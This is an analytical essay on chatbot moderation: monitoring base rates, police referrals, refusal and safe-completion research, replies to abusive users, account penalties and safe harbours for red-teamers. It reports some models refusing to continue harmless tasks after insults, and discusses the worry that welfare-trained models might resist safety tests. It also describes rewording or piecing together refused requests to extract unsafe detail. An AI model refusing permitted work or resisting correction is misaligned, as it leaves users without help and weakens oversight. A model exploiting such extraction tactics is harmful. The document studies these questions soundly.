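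Longer monitoring also gives a detector more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless users each month, and each month is independent, it will have flagged 46% of them at least once after a year (1 − 0.95¹²). In reality it would probably flag fewer people than that, because it would keep flagging the same ones, such as novelists.

Someone a company wrongly suspects can suffer far worse than an unhelpful answer. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes a Florida woman who was arrested after treating Claude like a diary. According to the arrest report, Claude's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, and a person reviewed them before the police became involved. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she faces a second-degree felony charge. Anthropic has not confirmed the case. A threat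 against a named office is a serious sign, but people also write in diaries about doing things they would never do.

Stored conversations can be used for other purposes too. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a Washington Post finding that chat histories had already featured in 12 legal cases. A user who knows this may avoid asking about an abusive partner or an illness, although people with such problems may have the most to gain from an answer.

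Caution about reporting users to the police can also lead to deaths. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for misuse related to violence, but had not told the police because it decided the activity did not meet its standard of an imminent and credible risk. The shooter also had a second account, as eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reported, which shows how easily a person can evade monitoring tied to individual accounts.

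After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives, and the government considered new rules. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued that companies should be more open about their safety practices instead of reporting more users. Privacy advocates quoted by Osman (2026), in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, warned that many people regard their conversations with chatbots as personal. To judge fairly whether OpenAI should have called the police about this account, we would need to know not only that a shooting followed but also how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone, which is the base-rate problem again.

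The case for watching people over time is strongest where the possible harm is death and a warning could prevent it. OpenAI currently limits its notes to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though it may extend them to biology and cybersecurity. Even within those limits it has treated cases differently. It said in an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Keeping and comparing everyone's conversations would be much harder to justify if the aim were to catch people who swear at a chatbot or ask it for erotica.

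Anthropic wants to go further in biology, arguing that companies need to retain data, check who their users are, and offer the most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users. Few people need such abilities, so most would be spared close monitoring, but scientists would have to give up some privacy before they had done anything suspicious. Checking who users are also would not show what they intend, since the people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, and at least one had a credible institution behind them.

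## Refusals, partial answers and replies to insults: what experiments found

A chatbot has to reply to an unclear request within seconds, before anyone can check whether the user is running fake accounts or writing a novel. It can answer in full, refuse, or do something in between. Some experiments have tested which replies users like and others which replies are safe, and the results do not always agree.

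### How users rated five kinds of reply

*Let Them Down Easy!* measured what users thought of replies to 20 of its questions, each paired with an innocent and a malicious motive for asking. For a question about which documents prove someone's identity, the innocent asker was a notary preparing for a signing and the malicious one was planning identity theft. The researchers kept only questions for which at least five out of six people had classified the motives as intended.

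The 480 participants, all in the United States, each took the innocent role for four questions and the malicious role for four others. They rated a prepared reply to each question on seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. Average satisfaction depended heavily on the style of the reply:

- Full answer: about 5.5.
- Partial answer, with general information but no usable specifics: 4.1.
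- Refusal with an explanation: 2.8.
- Redirection, which declines but offers related, safer information: 2.8.
- Flat refusal: 2.1.

The style of a reply explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, and motive explained 0.04%. The second figure is misleadingly low because motive raised the ratings of some replies and lowered those of others, and these effects largely cancelled out. Adding up the study's regression coefficients shows that people found a flat refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate in the malicious role than in the innocent one, but a full answer about 0.3 points less appropriate. Ratings of partial answers differed by only 0.2 points between the two roles, which makes a partial answer attractive when the motive is unknown.

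A reply that users like is not necessarily safe. People preferred full answers even when playing someone malicious, and a real identity thief presumably would too. The researchers had removed harmful content from all the replies, so the study could not measure danger. Some of the questions were as mild as "How do vaccines work?", and refusing them would be odd whatever the user's motive. People might tolerate refusals more readily when the questions are about explosives.

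The partial answers in this study were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing. A notary who got one might mistake an incomplete list of documents for a complete one. The ratings may not have captured this drawback.

### OpenAI's switch from judging requests to judging replies

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to decide whether a request was acceptable, and then to answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* shows how easily wording could change that decision. The company's o3 model gave technical details for igniting fireworks when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused to give them when the question was worded more bluntly.

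With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began training models on the safety of the reply instead. It calls the result a "safe completion". During training, one program scores each reply for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is the product of the two scores.

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars that unlock without a key. Working instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal might score only 0.1 for helpfulness but 1 for safety, so the reward is 0.1. A general overview might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so the reward is 0.6. Training therefore favours the overview.

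OpenAI's policy allows broad overviews of how car thieves work. Under that policy, a chatbot might reply to three people like this:

- Full answer: an owner asks how to protect a keyless car. The chatbot suggests a signal-blocking pouch for the key, a steering lock and a locked garage.
- Partial answer: someone asks how thieves steal such cars. The chatbot says that some relay the key's radio signal from inside the house and others steal the key, but leaves out the equipment and the steps.
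- Refusal: someone says they want to steal a neighbour's car tonight and asks how thieves do it. The chatbot declines to give even the overview, and may suggest a rental company.

The refusal shows that OpenAI still judges requests to some extent. A user who states a plan to do harm gets less information than one who doesn't mention it.

OpenAI compared the models using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on sensitive subjects. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. The new method made replies to ambiguous requests safer. It made little difference to safety on malicious requests overall, though replies to those about illegal acts were slightly less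 safe.

The new method also raised helpfulness on malicious requests by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of the rise could have come from politer refusals, because the scale gave a bare refusal 1 point and a reply with safety advice 2.

Outside reviewers broadly agreed with OpenAI's automatic graders. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, they judged 90% of the new method's replies safe, compared with 87% for the old method. They found the new method's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old method's in 30%. However, the reviewers relied on their own judgement, and someone who has never studied chemistry may miss a dangerous detail in a chemistry answer.

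### One task, three motives

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that people outside OpenAI can run. Its 805 requests are divided into 115 sets. Each set contains an innocent, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. Keeping the task the same makes it easier to tell whether a model is responding to the motive or just to an alarming subject.

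The researchers tested 20 models and used three main measures. Average safety is the share of all replies that are safe. Triplet safety is the share of sets in which the replies to all three versions are safe. A model that replied unsafely to exactly one version in every set would score 67% for average safety and 0% for triplet safety. Utility is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1 that drops to 0 if the reply is unsafe.

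| Model | Utility, all requests | Utility, ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

No model could be expected to score 1 on every request, because a model can give little safe help to someone with a malicious aim. GPT-5.4 was about as safe on average as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller model, but was more often safe across a whole set. Stronger models have come out since.

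Small changes in wording often changed whether a model replied safely. On average, models replied safely to all five wordings of 53% of ambiguous requests, unsafely to all five wordings of 21%, and safely to only some wordings of the remaining 25%. Someone who rewords a refused question at random therefore has a fair chance of getting an unsafe reply, even without knowing any jailbreaks.

Surprisingly, when models gave partial answers to ambiguous requests by replying in general terms, the grader judged 58% of the replies unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. A reply that leaves out the steps can still reveal to an attacker which weak point to target. When models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, the grader judged only 19% of the replies unsafe.

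These percentages do not prove that general answers cause the danger. The type of reply was up to the models, which may have given general answers mainly to the riskiest questions. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the 20 AI models under test. Its harm scores for ambiguous requests differed from the average human score by 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, while individual human raters differed from the other raters' average by 0.56.

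### The case for and against partial answers

One objection to partial answers is that general information can help an attacker. The 58% figure supports this, with the reservations above. Another objection is that an attacker can piece several partial answers together. For example, the overview of car theft mentions relaying a radio signal, so an attacker can ask about relays next. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* itself warns that attackers often start with a respectable pretext and then push for tools, quantities or code. The malware developer whom OpenAI banned similarly asked for harmless-looking pieces of a program.

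That case shows the tactic exists, but not how often it works. *OpenSafeIntent* and *Let Them Down Easy!* both tested single questions without follow-up. A better test would give three groups of testers an hour to assemble a forbidden set of instructions, one using a model that gives partial answers, one using a model that refuses flatly, and one using only a search engine. If the group with partial answers did no better than the group with only a search engine, the objection would be much weaker.

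Supporters of partial answers reply that flat refusals serve the harmless majority poorly. The low satisfaction ratings are good evidence that people dislike flat refusals, but how many of the people refused are harmless depends on the base rate, which is unknown.

Supporters also argue that refusing invites more attempts. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word, users either escalated or gave up. In WildChat, people were about twice as likely to repeat a sensitive story request after a refusal as after an ordinary answer. But neither result compares refusals with partial answers, which might also encourage people to keep asking by showing that the chatbot will discuss the subject.

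*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a middle position by keeping the refusal but adding reasons and safer alternatives. This gives an attacker less usable information than an overview does. It probably also satisfies users less, since explained refusals and redirections scored 2.8 for satisfaction.

The evidence so far favours answering a related, safer question over giving a vaguer answer to the original one. Someone who asks how keyless cars get stolen could get detailed advice on protecting one, which helps an owner but is of little use to a thief. Even with this approach, about one in five replies to ambiguous requests was unsafe. That failure rate would be unacceptable for questions about biological weapons, where one bad answer could contribute to many deaths.

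### Early experiments on insults

A user who only insults a chatbot is not seeking dangerous information, so the chatbot's reply matters mainly for its effect on the user and on anyone listening.

Early voice assistants mostly dodged insults. In 2020, Hyojin Chin and colleagues published experiments in which people insulted assistants that avoided the subject, showed empathy or hit back. People felt less angry and more guilty after the empathetic replies. The hope was that guilt would make them stop, but the experiments did not measure later behaviour. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), Cercas Curry and Rieser had already criticised an earlier study of this kind because its participants were told to insult the assistant. Someone who swears at a machine because a researcher asked them to may react differently from someone who does it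 at home for fun.

Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, studied people who were rude without being asked to be. They ran a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa from May to August 2020 and recorded 13,276 conversations in which users said something offensive. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual. In each conversation, the chatbot used one style of reply throughout, and the researchers counted how often the user was offensive again.

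| Reply to the first offensive remark | Users who offended again |
|---|---|
| Asks why the user said it | 95% |
| Declines to discuss it | 92% |
| Objects, then changes the subject | 47% |
| Declines, then changes the subject | 47% |
| Sympathises, then changes the subject | 43% |
| Declines, uses the user's name, then changes the subject | 41% |

Changing the subject made by far the biggest difference. The chatbot asked an unrelated question, such as who the user's favourite musician was, which gave the user something else to talk about. Asking why they had been offensive gave them an opening to repeat the offence.

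The evidence for empathy is much weaker. When both kinds of reply changed the subject, sympathetic ones did only about 3.5 percentage points better than plain avoidance, and the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the number of comparisons they made. They did not test sympathetic replies that kept to the same subject. The 41% figure for replies that used the user's name covers only users who had volunteered their names, and they may have been friendlier to begin with.

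Li and colleagues worried that a chatbot with a female voice that ignores sexual remarks might teach people that women will put up with them. Their figures suggest that the chatbot could object without making matters worse, because users offended again equally often whether or not it objected before changing the subject. The objections were mild, though, and the results do not show what would happen if a chatbot insulted people back. The study also did not follow users after the conversation, so some who behaved better during it may have been just as rude the next day.

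In a simulation described in *Please Be Nice* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), empathetic replies quickly reduced people's tendency to bully a robot, partly by making them feel remorse. The researchers warned that a person's underlying disposition might override this effect. In *Too good to be true*, however, a robot's public pleas had mixed results.

### What language models do when users insult them

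When users insult a modern chatbot, it is often in the middle of a task. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in July 2026 on harmless tasks such as fixing code or planning. Over five messages, a scripted user went from a polite request to frustration, insults and sustained abuse, in English or Chinese. Each model went through 48 of these conversations. Three other language models classified the replies, and human coders checked a large sample.

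The models' replies to the fifth message differed widely:

| Model | Said it would not continue | Did some work | Objected to the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 33% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 17% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 15% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 79% | 75% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 92% | 75% |

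Claude Fable 5 always said it was still available, but it did some work in only seven of its 48 replies. Grok 4.5 usually objected and carried on. Gemini 3.1 Pro often said only that it would leave the conversation, without mentioning the insults. Someone who lost their temper over broken code would get very different help from these models, though none of the requests were harmful.

No model said it would stop for good in its first three replies, and models said so in the fourth reply in only four of the 384 conversations. On the same tasks, models said this less often to users who stayed frustrated without becoming insulting (one of 64 conversations) than to users who insulted them (11 of 96). The set of conversations without insults was smaller and used different wording, so Guey and colleagues do not claim that the insults caused the difference.

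The test could not measure how the models' replies affected people, because its users were scripted and could not calm down, apologise or get angrier. The researchers also did not check whether an app would have ended the chat, which some companies now allow their models to do. The figures for work are uncertain too, because the models that classified the replies saw only the latest message and reply. If the last message contained only abuse, there may have been little work left to do.

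*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tested chatbots with real people who had posted toxic comments online. In 553 conversations, the chatbots tried to get them to reflect on their behaviour. Some users tried to manipulate or demean the chatbots, which never replied with anger or frustration. Many users found the advice helpful and thanked the chatbot, while others found it condescending. This shows that a calm chatbot can have a useful conversation with some people who have been abusive elsewhere. But because none of the chatbots got angry, the study cannot show that staying calm worked better than an angry reply would have.

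### What might work with children

Most of the evidence on children comes from studies of robots, and it suggests that appeals to sympathy are unreliable because children can notice that a robot seems upset and carry on anyway. In the laboratory experiment by Nishiwaki and colleagues, 15 of the 23 children said at least some of the robots had looked troubled, but only four said they felt sorry for them. Two said they didn't, and one of these thought it "perfectly fine if robots are in trouble".

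Nishiwaki and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a robot used love withdrawal, a parenting technique in which an adult responds to bad behaviour by becoming cold or distant. They say it showed potential against robot abuse. It might deter a child who wants the robot's attention, but building it into a toy for a lonely six-year-old seems questionable.

Neither these experiments nor the sessions with the always-friendly Curio toys tested how a talking toy should answer an insult. A toy could briefly object and then ask the child about something else, which worked on Alexa. Cercas Curry and Rieser recommend adapting replies to the user's age and the severity of the abuse, so if a six-year-old calls a toy ugly, it might skip the objection and just ask the new question. But if the child is insulting the toy because it won't be quiet, it shouldn't ask another question.

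## Account rules and legal protection for people who test AI

Besides choosing how its chatbot replies, a company can take action against a user, such as sending a warning email, suspending the account or calling the police. These measures matter more to testers than a refusal does, because a tester can lose access or be visited by the police by mistake.

### From a warning to the police

OpenAI and Anthropic describe much the same steps, which run roughly from mild to severe:

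- Warning: the company tells the user that something broke the rules. OpenAI says that attempts to bypass its safeguards can lead to one, and that a warning alone does not close the account.
- Tighter settings: the company keeps the account open but restricts it. Anthropic may slow down or limit a user's access, and OpenAI can stop people from sharing a particular chat.
- Ending the chat: the user can write nothing more in that conversation.
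- Suspension: the user loses access for a time.
- Ban: the company closes the account permanently.
- Report: the company gives information about the user to the police or another authority.

ChatGPT may end a conversation over concerns about violence, whereas Anthropic tells Claude not to end one if the user might be about to hurt themselves or someone else. Ending the chat stops a chatbot from helping someone plan an attack, but staying gives it a chance to calm someone who is desperate.

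OpenAI says it typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans people for egregious behaviour only in very limited circumstances. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude is not available, so it does not show how many of the users had tried a jailbreak.

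OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists three factors that affect the penalty: legal requirements, how severe the violation was and whether the user had broken the rules before. It does not list the user's motive, though the list may be incomplete. Severity and repetition are easier to establish than motive, but counting repeat violations works against someone who uses the same jailbreak every evening to read erotica.

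### How three companies' rules compare

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids intentionally bypassing Claude's restrictions, for example by jailbreaking, without Anthropic's prior authorisation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". Google's terms of service, as revised in May 2024, forbid jailbreaking except as part of Google's own safety and bug testing programmes.

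| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Bans them without prior authorisation | Bans them, along with unsolicited safety testing | Bans them outside its own testing programmes |
| Appeals | A form for bans, an email address for warnings | A link in the notice, or an online form | Users can appeal the loss of an account |
| Under-18s | Its terms have set a minimum age of 18 for its own apps; other companies' products for minors must follow extra rules | A separate teen version, with age prediction and sometimes an ID check | Teenagers can use Gemini, and parents can allow it for younger children |

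None of these rules makes an exception for curiosity. The British chatbot users who tried to get past a refusal just to explore would all have broken them, and so would a good-faith tester who planned to report every fault. OpenAI's wording is the broadest because it covers unsolicited safety testing, which someone could do without getting past any safeguard. The policy does not define the phrase. It presumably doesn't cover a user who asks whether 27 is prime, but it could cover a teenager who compares pictures of soccer players and ballet dancers to look for bias.

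The companies have a reasonable defence for such broad rules. If curiosity were an excuse, attackers would claim it too, and a company that had spotted one would have to argue about motive before closing the account. A broad rule avoids this, and staff can enforce it leniently. But testers then depend on the goodwill of the company, which may be less lenient with someone who has just embarrassed it in public.

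Anthropic says that meeting a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and OpenAI says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself get an account closed. A chemistry student who asks one alarming question and accepts the refusal should therefore be safe under either policy.

The appeals process is less predictable. Anthropic requires banned users to log in with the banned account to reach the form, and warns that replies are taking longer than usual. It lets them delete their account and, with some limits, export their data. OpenAI promises to reverse a penalty if an appeal succeeds, but may act against people who misuse the complaints process. Neither company's appeals page offers a reviewer from outside the company or sets a deadline for a decision, so a researcher with a paper due in a week could miss the due date even if the appeal succeeds.

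Age rules can affect how a tester is treated more than anything the tester types. OpenAI says that placing someone in its teen version does not deactivate the account, although failing to complete a required age check can. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, the default settings for teenagers hide explicit links in search results, and adults cannot start private conversations with teenagers in Sora, its video app. Tighter defaults let a company restrict a 15-year-old who keeps asking for violent stories without accusing them of anything. An adult misclassified as a teenager gets the same restrictions and may have to provide ID to lift them.

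### Anthropic's rule against cruelty to its models

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced that its policy would forbid "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which most companies do not regulate. The rule took effect on November 12 and appears in the same list as bans on bullying people and encouraging self-harm.

Anthropic's announcement narrowed the rule to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). The company exempts common kinds of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. A programmer can swear at Claude for breaking their code, and a novelist can have it play a prisoner under torture.

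These exemptions are in the announcement but not in the policy, where the rule is a single line. A user who reads only the policy has to guess what "needless" means. The announcement offers some protection, because Anthropic would look foolish if it punished people for something it had publicly said was allowed. Anthropic could easily add the exemptions to the policy too.

The main penalty for abuse is mild. On Claude.ai and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the primary response is still to let Claude end the conversation, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the wording does not mention bans. But the same policy lets Anthropic suspend or terminate the access of anyone it suspects of a violation, with no exception for the abuse rule,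 so a ban for cruelty is possible even if Anthropic does not plan to use it much.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats. The models may do so only when the user asks or, as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. The user can then immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so ending a chat delays a determined abusive user only briefly.

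Anthropic's main reason was the possible welfare of the model. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning whether its interests matter for their own sake, but wants to take easy precautions in case it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a pattern of "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. These results are much stronger evidence of how the model behaves than of whether it feels anything, because a model trained on human writing and taught to avoid harm could behave this way without feelings. The argument for the precaution does not depend on believing that Claude suffers, because the precaution is easy to take.

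*Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) notes that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the premise that AI could be conscious. He also objects to protecting model welfare for a reason that does not depend on whether AI could be conscious. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he called such protection "very dangerous" because, he said, models that learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control. For example, a model that valued its own comfort might resist an unpleasant safety test.

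Suleyman's worry about control is a stronger objection to how companies train models than to a rule for users. Anthropic could forbid people to torment Claude without telling Claude anything. Claude's ability to end chats is closer to what he fears because it lets the model withdraw from a user, but the user can start a new chat immediately and Anthropic can remove the feature. Researchers could test his prediction by training two copies of a model that differ only in what they learn about their own welfare, then checking which accepts correction more willingly.

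### Would the rule catch someone who was only curious?

Suppose someone has read that Claude can end chats, and insults it for thirty messages to find out when it will do so. Unless they mention this purpose, the transcript looks like abuse. If they do mention it, Claude can't check whether it's true, and someone who simply enjoys being cruel could say the same thing.

The exemption for model testing should cover this person, since it does not require testers to be professionals. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) says the policy leaves open how Anthropic will judge borderline cases. Professional research can look as bad as amateur curiosity. For example, Guey and colleagues used a script to insult two Claude models over dozens of conversations, and anyone who saw only the messages would have found them sustained, abusive and pointless.

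Claude's ability to end a chat may also attract some of the behaviour it is meant to stop. Children in Osaka kept blocking a robot partly, it seems, because it reacted, and ending a chat is a more interesting reaction than a polite reply. Users who are only curious can see the feature work without insulting Claude. Anthropic lets them ask for a demonstration, and Claude will end the chat after checking that they understand.

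Curious users are fairly safe under this rule, mainly because the penalty is small. If Claude wrongly ends a chat, the person loses a few minutes. If Anthropic suspended accounts over the same chats, it would need a much better way to distinguish curiosity from cruelty, which are often hard to tell apart from the conversation alone. Goa reports that there are no published figures on how often Claude ends chats, so outsiders cannot tell how many users it has misjudged.

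Under Anthropic's policy, the testing exemption covers someone who insults Claude to see how it reacts, but someone who tries a jailbreak for the same reason needs authorisation first. This distinction is defensible if the jailbreak could reveal something dangerous, since an insult cannot. It is harder to defend when the jailbreak is only meant to get Claude to name its biggest pet peeve.

### When a ban was too weak a response

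Critics argue that OpenAI made the opposite mistake when it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not tell the police until after the shooting.

OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that its automated system had detected the account, and that staff then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts, which described scenarios involving gun violence.

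Those employees may not have agreed with each other. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports its claim that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. No court has ruled on that claim. If it is true, the detection and the first human judgement both worked, and the leaders' final decision was the failure. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April, but The Next Web (2026) noted that his letter did not acknowledge the recommendation or describe any specific policy change.

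OpenAI had already made some changes by then. It still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but it now accepts that a user may pose one without ever stating a target, method or time. It consulted mental health, behavioural and police experts on the criteria and promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. The official threshold has barely changed, but staff need less evidence to decide that a case meets it.

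OpenAI says the revised rules would have sent this case to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*). The claim is plausible but easy to make afterwards, and the public cannot check it without the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI says it is cooperating with the police investigation. Even with the transcripts, nobody could be sure that a call to the police in June would have prevented a shooting eight months later.

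The ban did little by itself because the attacker had a second account. A ban works reasonably well when the danger comes from what the chatbot provides, such as working malware, but it doesn't protect others from a dangerous person, and it may leave the company unable to see what that person says next. If OpenAI thought the conversations were serious enough for a ban, it also needed to work out separately who else might be at risk.

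Reporting everyone who describes a shooting would be a bad policy. Most of them are probably writing stories, joking or upset, and when attackers are rare, even an accurate flag will mostly pick out harmless people. Van Dort's article argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, while Geist wants more openness about companies' practices rather than more reports. A law could do both by setting one reporting threshold for every company and requiring each to publish how many accounts its staff reviewed, how many they referred and how often the police found a real danger. Without such figures, lawmakers and companies can only guess where to set the threshold, and they will tend to lower it after a single terrible case.

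### Safe harbours for people who look for faults

Good-faith testers who report a dangerous jailbreak to the company must admit to breaking its rules, so some stay quiet. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms and enforcement discourage independent safety research because researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. The fear has some basis, since the image-generator company Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films.

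Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who keep to stated conditions. In the legal part, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow accepted practice for disclosing faults. In the technical part, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for this testing. Researchers need both, since a promise not to sue is little help if they lose the access they need to test.

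Companies already give selected researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues consider this a poor substitute, partly because the companies choose who gets it. They suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, or that suspended researchers could appeal to an independent reviewer. They also object that Anthropic and Meta reserved the final say on whether a tester had acted in good faith, which left each company judging its own critics.

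The group's second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), deals with what happens after someone finds a fault. It calls for standard fault reports, rules of conduct for researchers, and programmes that accept reports of a wide range of faults and protect the people who submit them. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports between companies, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Such a system would have helped the interviewee in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* who found the hole in the children's story website.

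Computer security researchers already have some protection of this kind. In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. To qualify, a person must be testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that type of product or service safer.

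The policy leaves large gaps in protection for people who test AI. It guides federal prosecutors, so a state could still bring charges, and a company could still sue or close the tester's account. It also concerns security flaws, which clearly include a trick that makes an agent leak passwords but may not include a prompt that makes a chatbot praise forced labour.

HackerOne tried to fill this second gap in January 2026 with a standard promise called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to exempt researchers from terms of service that would forbid it. The promise covers only systems the company owns, so a researcher who tests a shop's chatbot may have permission from the shop but not from the company whose model the chatbot uses.

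The published rules of the biggest developers still rely on advance permission. Anthropic's policy allows people to use Claude for security research on systems they own, or within an authorised programme that rewards or accepts reports of faults. That exemption doesn't cover jailbreaking Claude itself, which requires Anthropic's authorisation. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, possibly with written terms. These arrangements suit a university laboratory that plans its work months ahead, but they don't help someone who finds a fault by chance and immediately tests how serious it is.

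### Keeping attackers out of the safe harbour

Companies worry that attackers would claim to be researchers, and some certainly would. The extortionist in Anthropic's misuse report had already claimed rewards for reporting faults. The Justice Department's policy already states that calling something research does not excuse bad faith, and it gives extortion as an example.

The usual conditions deal with the problem by judging what people do, which leaves less to depend on what they say they intended. A company could require testers to:

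- use their own accounts and test data, not other people's;
- stop once they have shown that the fault exists;
- report it promptly and privately, with enough detail for someone to reproduce it;
- wait an agreed time before publishing;
- demand no payment beyond any reward on offer.

Someone who gets a shopping agent to reveal one fake customer's address, stops, and writes to the company would meet all of these conditions, but someone who downloads 10,000 real addresses before writing to the company would not, even if they sent the same email.

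An attacker would gain little from the legal protection in a safe harbour, because it covers only people who keep to its conditions, and stealing data or running a scam breaks them. The technical protection, against account suspension, is riskier because a company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the testing is still going on, before it has a report to judge. If claiming to be a researcher delayed a suspension by even a day, attackers would routinely make the claim.

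Registration before testing would reduce that risk, because the company would know which accounts to leave alone and an independent body would have checked who owns them. But it favours people with institutions behind them. The jailbreaker who did inventory at a weed farm might not pass a university's checks, and the person who discovered a flaw at midnight would not have registered. A fast appeal to an independent reviewer would help them more. They could still lose access for a few days, but they could get it back by showing what they had found and reported.

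Requiring testers to stop early and report privately works less well for the most dangerous information. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious still has the explanation after reporting it. It is reasonable to require advance permission for tests involving biological weapons, and Anthropic already runs a verification programme through which life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards. But requiring permission to test whether a chatbot can be talked into insults, wrong arithmetic or giving away PlayStations mostly deters the people who would have reported the fault.
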